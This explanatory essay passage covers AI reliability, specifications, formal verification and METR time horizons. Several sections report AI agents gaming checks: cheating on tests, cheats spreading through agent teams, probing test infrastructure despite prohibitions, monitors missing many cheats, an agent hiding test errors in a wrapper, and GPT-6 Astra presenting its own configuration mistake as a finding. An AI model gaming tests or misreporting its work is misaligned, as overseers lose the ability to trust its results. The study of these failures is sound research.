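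An agent's teammates also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. A model that cheats 0.8% of the time on its own may therefore cheat more often in a team like this.

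My reading of these results would be too generous if it stopped at the percentages, since even a low rate adds up.

At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that gave agents 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cheats a day. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because stronger models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to spot. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors that caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks.

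### Instructions in prose

Much of what an objective leaves out is too obvious for people to mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with contracts, which can't cover every situation either. A contract to carry boxes across a room needn't mention a vase in the way, because the worker knows from custom and common sense to walk round it. A numerical objective doesn't supply that background knowledge, but a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who wouldn't want the vase broken. The best argument for stating objectives in prose is that such a model can infer what the writer left out.

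Small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on puzzles with contradictory tests. In the loosest, they told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so cheating satisfied half of the instruction. When they left out the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time. When they told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong, in the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

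On the larger tasks, the strict wording helped less, and GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time. Giving it a way to hand a faulty task back to a person cut the rate to 9%. This option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. Others stopped searching the web for solutions and started probing the test's infrastructure, so a list of forbidden methods can fail to cover the method a model tries next.

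Users' complaints suggest that gaming a score is only a small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, and people don't post about agents that do what they were asked. But the pattern is plausible, because users can easily ask for a bug fix and forget to add that the agent should leave the rest of the program alone.

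Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. Models met 41.1% of the tested requirements without being told about them. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement didn't reliably solve this, because the models of the time missed items in long lists and some requirements conflicted. Newer models follow long instructions better and can point out conflicting requirements, but they can't remove the conflict.

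AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave and ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons and trusting the model's judgement, though it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. It warns that a rigid rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

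*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for contradictions and gaps in such documents. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as a business's profits and fairness to poorer customers. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

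Models from different companies may differ because their makers want different things. Disagreements among OpenAI's models are more informative because those models share a specification. Where they disagreed sharply, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break it frequently. Some of its principles conflicted. For instance, a model should assume that users mean well but also withhold dangerous help, and a request can call for both. Three AI judges agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with the specification, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

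The researchers chose difficult requests, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a contradiction. They show that two capable readers can apply the same text and reach different verdicts. Such disagreement matters for training because developers often have an AI grade answers against the written principles, then train the model to maximize that numerical grade. Where the text is vague, the model can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

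### Formal safety properties

A proof would remove the grader's discretion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

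For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe the range of ways a patient's blood sugar could respond to insulin, meals and exercise. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the pump's doses keep the chance within that limit for every response the world model allows.

A small program could check each proposed dose against the world model before the pump delivered it, and switch to a cautious standard dose if the check failed. The proof then wouldn't need to account for the AI's parameters, however large or hard to understand the AI was.

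Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this won't work for the dangers people fear most. He points to the gap between any model and the world, and to the complexity of what the model would have to cover. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a model of human biology far beyond anything scientists have, as well as detailed measurements of the bodies and surroundings involved. Dickson doubts that AI will supply all this before the dangers arrive.

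Dickson's objection is strong against a specification like "cause no harm" but weaker against narrower ones. For example, a laboratory could let its machine make only sequences from an approved list, and proving that the software obeys the list requires no biology. However, the machine then couldn't make anything new, even if it would be useful. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes the verifier much easier to build, but it helps less with the biology and the measurements, which were his main concern.

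Some tools prove properties of neural networks directly. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, and another outputs x − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative. The network subtracts the second output from the first, and we want to prove that the result is never negative. A quick calculation bounds each output separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the calculation guarantees only that the result is at least −0.5. It ignores that both outputs depend on the same x.

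Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the result is never negative. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the result is x, which isn't negative. If x is larger, the first output is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the result still can't be negative. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification can still be practical because one quick calculation often settles a huge group of cases.

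Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) applied a more refined version of this approach to 300-unit networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that certain networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can verify some networks with millions of parameters.

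The drone networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" is easy to write as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for a cat in a photograph. Verifiers of image recognisers therefore usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph won't change the label. The proof can hold even if the network has mistaken the cat for a dog, in which case small changes won't correct the mistake. The proof also doesn't cover a new photograph in which the cat has moved slightly to the left, because too many pixels change.

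Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the networks these verifiers can handle, but even a faster verifier would need a property to prove. A useful property for an insulin pump is that it never exceeds a maximum dose. The harm from a chatbot's medical advice depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody has found an equivalent property to prove.

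## AI that writes specifications, code and proofs

People can state many properties of ordinary software exactly, and with AI, proving them takes far less work. In a fully automated pipeline, AI turns a person's request into a formal specification, then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI for a program that finds the middle price in a list. For 10, 20 and 90, the answer is 20. But the list 10, 20, 30, 40 has two middle prices, so the specification must define whether the answer is 20, 30 or their average, 25. If the AI specifies the lower one, it can write a program that returns 20 and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker will accept the proof even if the shopkeeper wanted 25.

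Machines can check some of the earlier steps too. Lean rejects a badly formed specification, an automatic prover can often show that at least one output satisfies it, and a test can compare it with the shopkeeper's examples. But these checks would miss the wrong middle price unless one of her examples had an even number of prices.

The proof may also cover only part of the program. Proof languages such as Lean and Rocq suit pure calculation, so an agent can write the calculations in one of them and leave tasks like reading files to ordinary code, which it then tests. Even the verified part relies on other code to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes random tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The fault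 was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, so it was in the trusted base.

Trying to prove code correct can be useful even without a finished proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's toolkit for building agents into formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this result because formalizing code forces people and AI models to spell out their assumptions. But they argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Their employer sells help with those choices, but recent evidence mostly supports their argument.

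### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced the proofs in October 2026. They started from fuzz tests, short programs that feed random bytes to a library and check for crashes. Developers had already written these tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs them continuously. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem stating that no input smaller than 64 megabytes makes the test crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

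*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first compiles a library and its test into a single program for a RISC-V processor. For libraries in C and C++, it adds checks that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes. It combines this program with a mathematical description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, then automatically generates a theorem. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves a new theorem about the repaired version.

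An agent could make the theorem easy to prove by breaking the library. For example, a version that returned an error for every input would never crash. The pipeline's developers therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

The project covered 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

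People took about 20 person-years to verify the seL4 kernel, so this is far less work. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, though, because the seL4 proof rules out wrong behaviour as well as crashes, and a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer every time.

Claude still found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate.

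Nobody had to write a new specification because hardly anyone wants a program to crash, whatever the program is for. That makes crashing an unusually convenient test oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever decides whether an output is right. Some fuzz tests check more than that. For example, a test of a compression library may compress data, decompress it and crash deliberately if the result differs from the original. A proof that the test never crashes then also shows that no data is lost.

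An existing text can also supply a specification. In an earlier project called lf-lean, Theorem had AI translate the 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean. A general rule defined when a translation was equivalent to the original, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each statement. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its compression format.

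Anthropic and Theorem stated the theorems' limits. The 64-megabyte limit is adjustable, but raising it means repeating the proof. The theorems also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on the modelled processor and version of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other types of processor, usually without the extra memory checks, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions they use. They are still good evidence about the source code that all versions share. Claude also failed to prove some of the libraries it tried, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

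### One way of using a library

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz tests as specifications because each test usually calls the library in just one way. Their example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. When a program requests bytes, the library mistakenly compares the request with the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes remaining.

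Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program makes two reads of 40 bytes each. The first works. The second should return the last 24 bytes, but the library checks the request against the total size instead of the bytes remaining, so it reads another 40 and goes 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test never reveals this because it opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total size, so the mistake makes no difference and the test provably never crashes.

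Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the fuzz tests called only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The researchers also had AI write broader tests, which called 89.3%.

| Library | Functions called by the fuzz test | Functions called by the broader test |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100% |
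| simdjson (reading data files) | 13.1% | 90.3% |
| libpcap (capturing network traffic) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON (reading data files) | 6.5% | 100% |

A function counts as covered in these percentages if the test calls it at all. A fuzz test could therefore score 100% and still miss the bug in the example, as the test there does.

The broader tests treat their input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close". A proof about every input then covers every sequence that such a list can express. But if a program reads from a stream it has already closed, the resulting crash is the caller's fault, not the library's. The test has to skip calls like that, so somebody has to specify which uses are legal, as well as requiring that the library does not crash.

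AI agents worked out the rules for using each library from its code and documentation. They found 234 rules about the order of calls. For example, a program may read from a stream only between opening and closing it. Lim and colleagues then reviewed the tests by hand and didn't need to rewrite any. They left out two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each because the tests would have been too big to review properly.

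Even a short test can exclude legitimate uses without anyone noticing. The broader test for the example library allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues criticise the fuzz test for ignoring programs that have several open. The broader test also stores a stream's length in a single byte, so it never opens one longer than 255 bytes. Lim and colleagues aim to cover every well-behaved program, but a proof about this test would miss a fault that affects only longer streams.

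Lim and colleagues released their tests as challenges for AI provers. These theorems should be much harder to prove than those based on fuzz tests, because a proof about a fuzz test can follow one fixed series of calls, while a proof about a broader test has to hold after any number of calls. The prover needs to find a fact that stays true throughout, such as that the current position never passes the end of the stream. This fact is false in the example library, so trying to prove it would expose the bug. Just running the broader tests has already found new bugs in the real libraries.

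How well AI can produce such proofs at scale is not yet known. Proofs have recently become cheaper partly because provers have improved and partly because the theorems were chosen to suit the provers.

*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes similar work on curl, which transfers data over the internet, and libuv, which handles tasks such as reading files. A coding agent writes the setting in which a verification tool will examine part of the program. Separate checks guard against settings that hide real errors or produce false alarms. With the agent's settings, existing tools can find known errors from the projects' history. This is a fair first test, but it is easier to set up a tool to find known errors than new ones.

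### Checking specifications against human ones

The CLEVER benchmark grades AI-written specifications by comparing them with specifications that people wrote. It has 161 short programming tasks, each with a description in English and a reference specification in Lean. The AI must write its own specification from the description and prove that it is equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the first tests, in 2025, the best AI system completed all of these steps for one task.

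*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer agents on the benchmark, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result rose from one task to 59. When the reference was sound, the agents wrote a program and proved it correct between 67.9% and 92.3% of the time.

Many of the remaining failures came from faults in the reference specifications rather than from the agents. Sosso and colleagues found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, usually because it was too loose. CLEVER's creators reviewed these cases and accepted them all. An earlier study that looked for faults by running tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

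Sound references also caused problems when the English allowed more than one reading. For example, one specification might take the lower of two middle prices and another might take their average. Both may be reasonable, but they aren't equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks where the agents' reading was defensible but differed from the reference.

They tried to solve this with better instructions. Guidelines and worked examples raised the number of valid specifications Claude wrote in a single round from 147 to 157, but the number equivalent to the references fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to cover all the reasonable readings of each of the 105 tasks it had not matched with the guidelines, writing up to four specifications per task. Only 24 of those tasks had a sound reference, and Claude matched it in nine. Even with several attempts, Claude often left out the reading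 that the benchmark's creators had in mind.

Checking for equivalence can also reward a useless specification. Suppose one specification requires a number greater than 5 and less than 3, and another requires an even number that is also odd. No output satisfies either, so they accept the same outputs and are equivalent. An AI would therefore get full marks for writing an impossible specification if the reference was also impossible.

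Over three rounds, Claude wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, or 98.8%. This figure is much less certain than the count of faulty references. The agents judged the validity of their own specifications, and Sosso and colleagues inspected only Claude's work, for evident errors. CLEVER's creators reviewed the faults in their own specifications but did not assess the quality of Claude's. The tasks are also short and come from HumanEval, a set of programming puzzles public since 2021, so the models have probably seen them in training.

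The audit is therefore strong evidence that people who write specifications for a living get many of them wrong, even for small, self-contained functions. It also suggests that AI may now do better on such functions, but it is little evidence about a billing system, where the description leaves out far more of the intention.

### Proofs that establish very little

A proof can be worth little because the specification is too weak, or because nothing in the proof connects the specification to the program, even if the specification describes the middle price perfectly.

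*Verified but Vacuous*, a study from November 2026, suggests that this is common. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 1.9% tied the program to a separate specification. The study identified these ties with a syntactic check, which is based on how the code is written rather than what it means. Such a check can misclassify unusual code, so the exact percentage matters less than the size of the gap. Even among programs properly tied to a specification, between 11% and 15% failed hidden tests. Those specifications must have omitted or misstated something the tests required.

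Tests can be empty in the same way. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a test written by an AI agent that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught any error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the test, and removed the wrapper. The test then failed, revealing a real bug.

### Recovering rules that nobody wrote down

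Many faults never cause a crash. An online shop's program might run normally and use memory correctly, yet let a customer claim the same refund twice. This is a logic bug, meaning that the program breaks a rule about how it should work. Such rules are often implicit. The shop's developers may never have written down "one refund per purchase" because it seemed too obvious.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that when a program has no formal specification, a model can infer many of the missing rules without an elaborate system around it. But when the model reports a bug, somebody still has to confirm that the rule exists and that the program breaks it.

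Maaz and colleagues measured how often such claims are right. Their agent reads a function's name, documentation and comments, infers what should always be true of its results, and writes a test. If the test fails, the agent checks whether the program or the test is at fault before it reports a bug. Using Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the agent produced 984 reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. The model's own scores were a fairly good guide to which reports were right, and 86% of the highest-scoring reports described real bugs.

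One of the bugs was in NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution contains only positive ones. The agent wrote a test based on this property. It identified the bug correctly but proposed the wrong fix. The researchers traced the bug to a calculation that lost precision when it subtracted nearly equal numbers, and NumPy's developers accepted their fix.

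In another package, a function was supposed to split a collection of data into pieces, but it kept returning the first piece. The agent caught the bug by checking that the pieces could be joined to recreate the original, a requirement nobody had to give it.

A model can also turn a programmer's comments into postconditions. In 2024 Madeline Endres, Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on a collection of past bugs in real Java projects. The postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, about one in eight. To count as catching a bug, a postcondition had to hold for the repaired program and fail for the faulty one. This required an input that triggered the bug, which the collection supplied, so finding unknown bugs this way would be harder. Newer models would probably catch more, but even they may be unable to infer the rule that a bug breaks if neither the comment nor the code contains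 any clue to it.

Sometimes a model infers a sensible rule that the developers never intended. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a function in the package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter. Easter always falls on a Sunday, so the agent reported a bug when the function sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. But the function can give its answer in the Julian calendar, which is now 13 days behind the ordinary one. Orthodox Easter in 2024 was on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. A program that treats 22 April 2024 as an ordinary date will compute the weekday as Monday.

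The developers replied that the function was working as intended but agreed that the point was subtle. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only the people who maintain it can decide which property is right.

The agent might have avoided the false report by asking the maintainers whether the Julian setting should return 22 April or 5 May for 2024, much as TiCoder asks users short questions about ambiguous requests. The maintainers could have answered in a few seconds, without reading any formal notation. Knowing to ask this is the difficult part, and the agent had no reason to ask while it assumed that every date was in the ordinary calendar.

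## Whether AI reliability follows what can be checked

An AI agent can run a test on a Python package in seconds, but only the package's maintainers can decide whether the date it gives for Easter must be a Sunday. Some AI researchers think this difference largely explains which tasks AI learns to do well.

Wei (2025) pointed out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku takes many attempts, but checking a finished one is quick. An essay can take longer to check than to write, because every fact has to be confirmed. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do everything that is both solvable and easy to check.

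*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wei's post, lists five conditions that make checking easy. There is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check's result closely matches the answer's quality, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. People can create some of these conditions in advance, for example by writing down the answer to a competition problem.

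Karpathy made a similar argument in a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quoted. Karpathy thought the important question was how far an AI can "practice" a task. To do so, the AI must be able to start again after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and a program must be able to score each one.

Wei's software example is an app like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which anyone can try out in a few minutes. Unlike a Sudoku, which has one answer to check, the app keeps producing new outputs for as long as people use it, so a few minutes of use can't show that it never loses a photograph or lets a stranger read private messages.

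### What a checker does

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a checker finds that four are right. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn methods that no person knew. If all 16 attempts are wrong, a pass-or-fail checker gives the model nothing to learn from, so it helps to have a checker that can rank them.

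Once a model is trained, a checker lets people have it make many attempts and keep a good one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 is right. Without a checker, someone with 50 different answers wouldn't know which to use.

When right answers are rare, a checker has to reject nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a set of tests passes every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones would pass, so about 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Training on such tests can also teach a model to cheat on them. Proof checkers have had bugs, but they come far closer than such tests to accepting only valid answers, so a model can search through a huge number of failed proofs to find a valid one.

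### Progress where checking is easy

Mathematics in 2026 went much as Wei's argument would predict. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, and proof checkers confirmed the results before most mathematicians could follow them. But these proofs are evidence of ability rather than reliability, because a company can discard a thousand failed attempts and publish the one that Lean accepts.

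The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI companies had also put special effort into programming and mathematics, probably in part because the answers are easy to check. This makes the effect of easy checking hard to separate from the effect of the extra effort.

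Epoch has also given AI the kind of work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

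In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

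The more checkable work did better, as the hypothesis predicts, but it still did not pass. Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why nothing passed. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

Figures from inside OpenAI fit the hypothesis less well. The company published them in *Research acceleration* (2026), and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the main results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Engineers can usually test inference code by comparing its speed and output with those of the old version. If ease of checking were all that mattered, agents should do better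 at writing this code than at monitoring training runs, but a task can be easy to check and still too hard for the model.

### Progress where checking is hard

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently added tasks whose results take judgement to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. However, they are still weak at some of them. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

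Todd (2026) objects in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. One of his examples is a benchmark that compares models' scores with experts' scores for over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% of them.

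Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, and the history of chatbots supports him. For years companies have trained chatbots on people's choices between two answers. That was enough to make them good at conversation and summaries, even though nobody could specify what makes either one good. But people are slower and more expensive than a proof checker, and they sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. A model trained on their choices learns to produce answers they prefer, which usually, but not always, means doing the task well.

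Todd's evidence comes from benchmarks, which can measure progress only on tasks that somebody has found a way to score. It therefore mostly leaves out the least checkable work, such as choosing a research direction that will produce useful results in ten years. The results so far support a weaker form of Wei's law, in which AI improves much faster on tasks that are easy to check but still improves on others.

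### How errors add up

An agent that can do something may not do it every time, and small failure rates add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over the parts of a large program. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and the agent finishes successfully 90% of the time. According to METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, AI can handle longer tasks than it used to mainly because it has become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

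But an agent can only repair an error it notices. Crashes are easy to notice because they produce error messages. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. No program flagged the mistake, and Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

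### Time horizons

METR sums up a model's ability with a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, not by how long the AI works. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

People who rely on an agent usually want it to succeed more than half the time. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). This chance is 80% when t is about 0.32h and 99% when t is about 0.0145h.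 A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of 23 minutes.

METR also estimates 80% horizons from its test results, and these are shorter than a constant failure rate implies. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

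| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The last row is very uncertain. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, Cotra (2026), who works there, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths may also explain some of the gap between the last two columns. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30% and raise their 80% horizons by around 20%. That would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 10 hours and an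 80% horizon of about 76 minutes, but a constant failure rate would still predict an 80% horizon of over three hours.

A better explanation is that models fail at particular tasks rather than at random moments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that always fails at a third of tasks of a given length cannot reach an 80% success rate at that length, however reliable it is on the others.

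The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A constant failure rate per minute would instead make a model with a long horizon about 15 times as likely to fail at the 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

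The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

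METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result. Ord's method probably overestimates the 99% horizons, since it already overestimates the 80% ones. If a model always fails at even 2% of the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon.

These horizons also come from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, and has found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when graders judge the whole result.

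Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the difference between benchmark results and results on companies' own work is enormous. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Much of that gap must come from the extrapolation, because METR's own tests in November gave horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50% success. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, an 80% horizon measured in minutes would mean that somebody has to check most of the longer work agents do.

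### Measuring more than the success rate

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how reliable they are. Suppose each completes 70% of its tasks, which are spread evenly across ten kinds. One always succeeds at the same seven kinds, so its user can give it those and do the other three herself. The other succeeds at every kind 70% of the time, so it has a 17% chance of getting a given kind right five times in a row.

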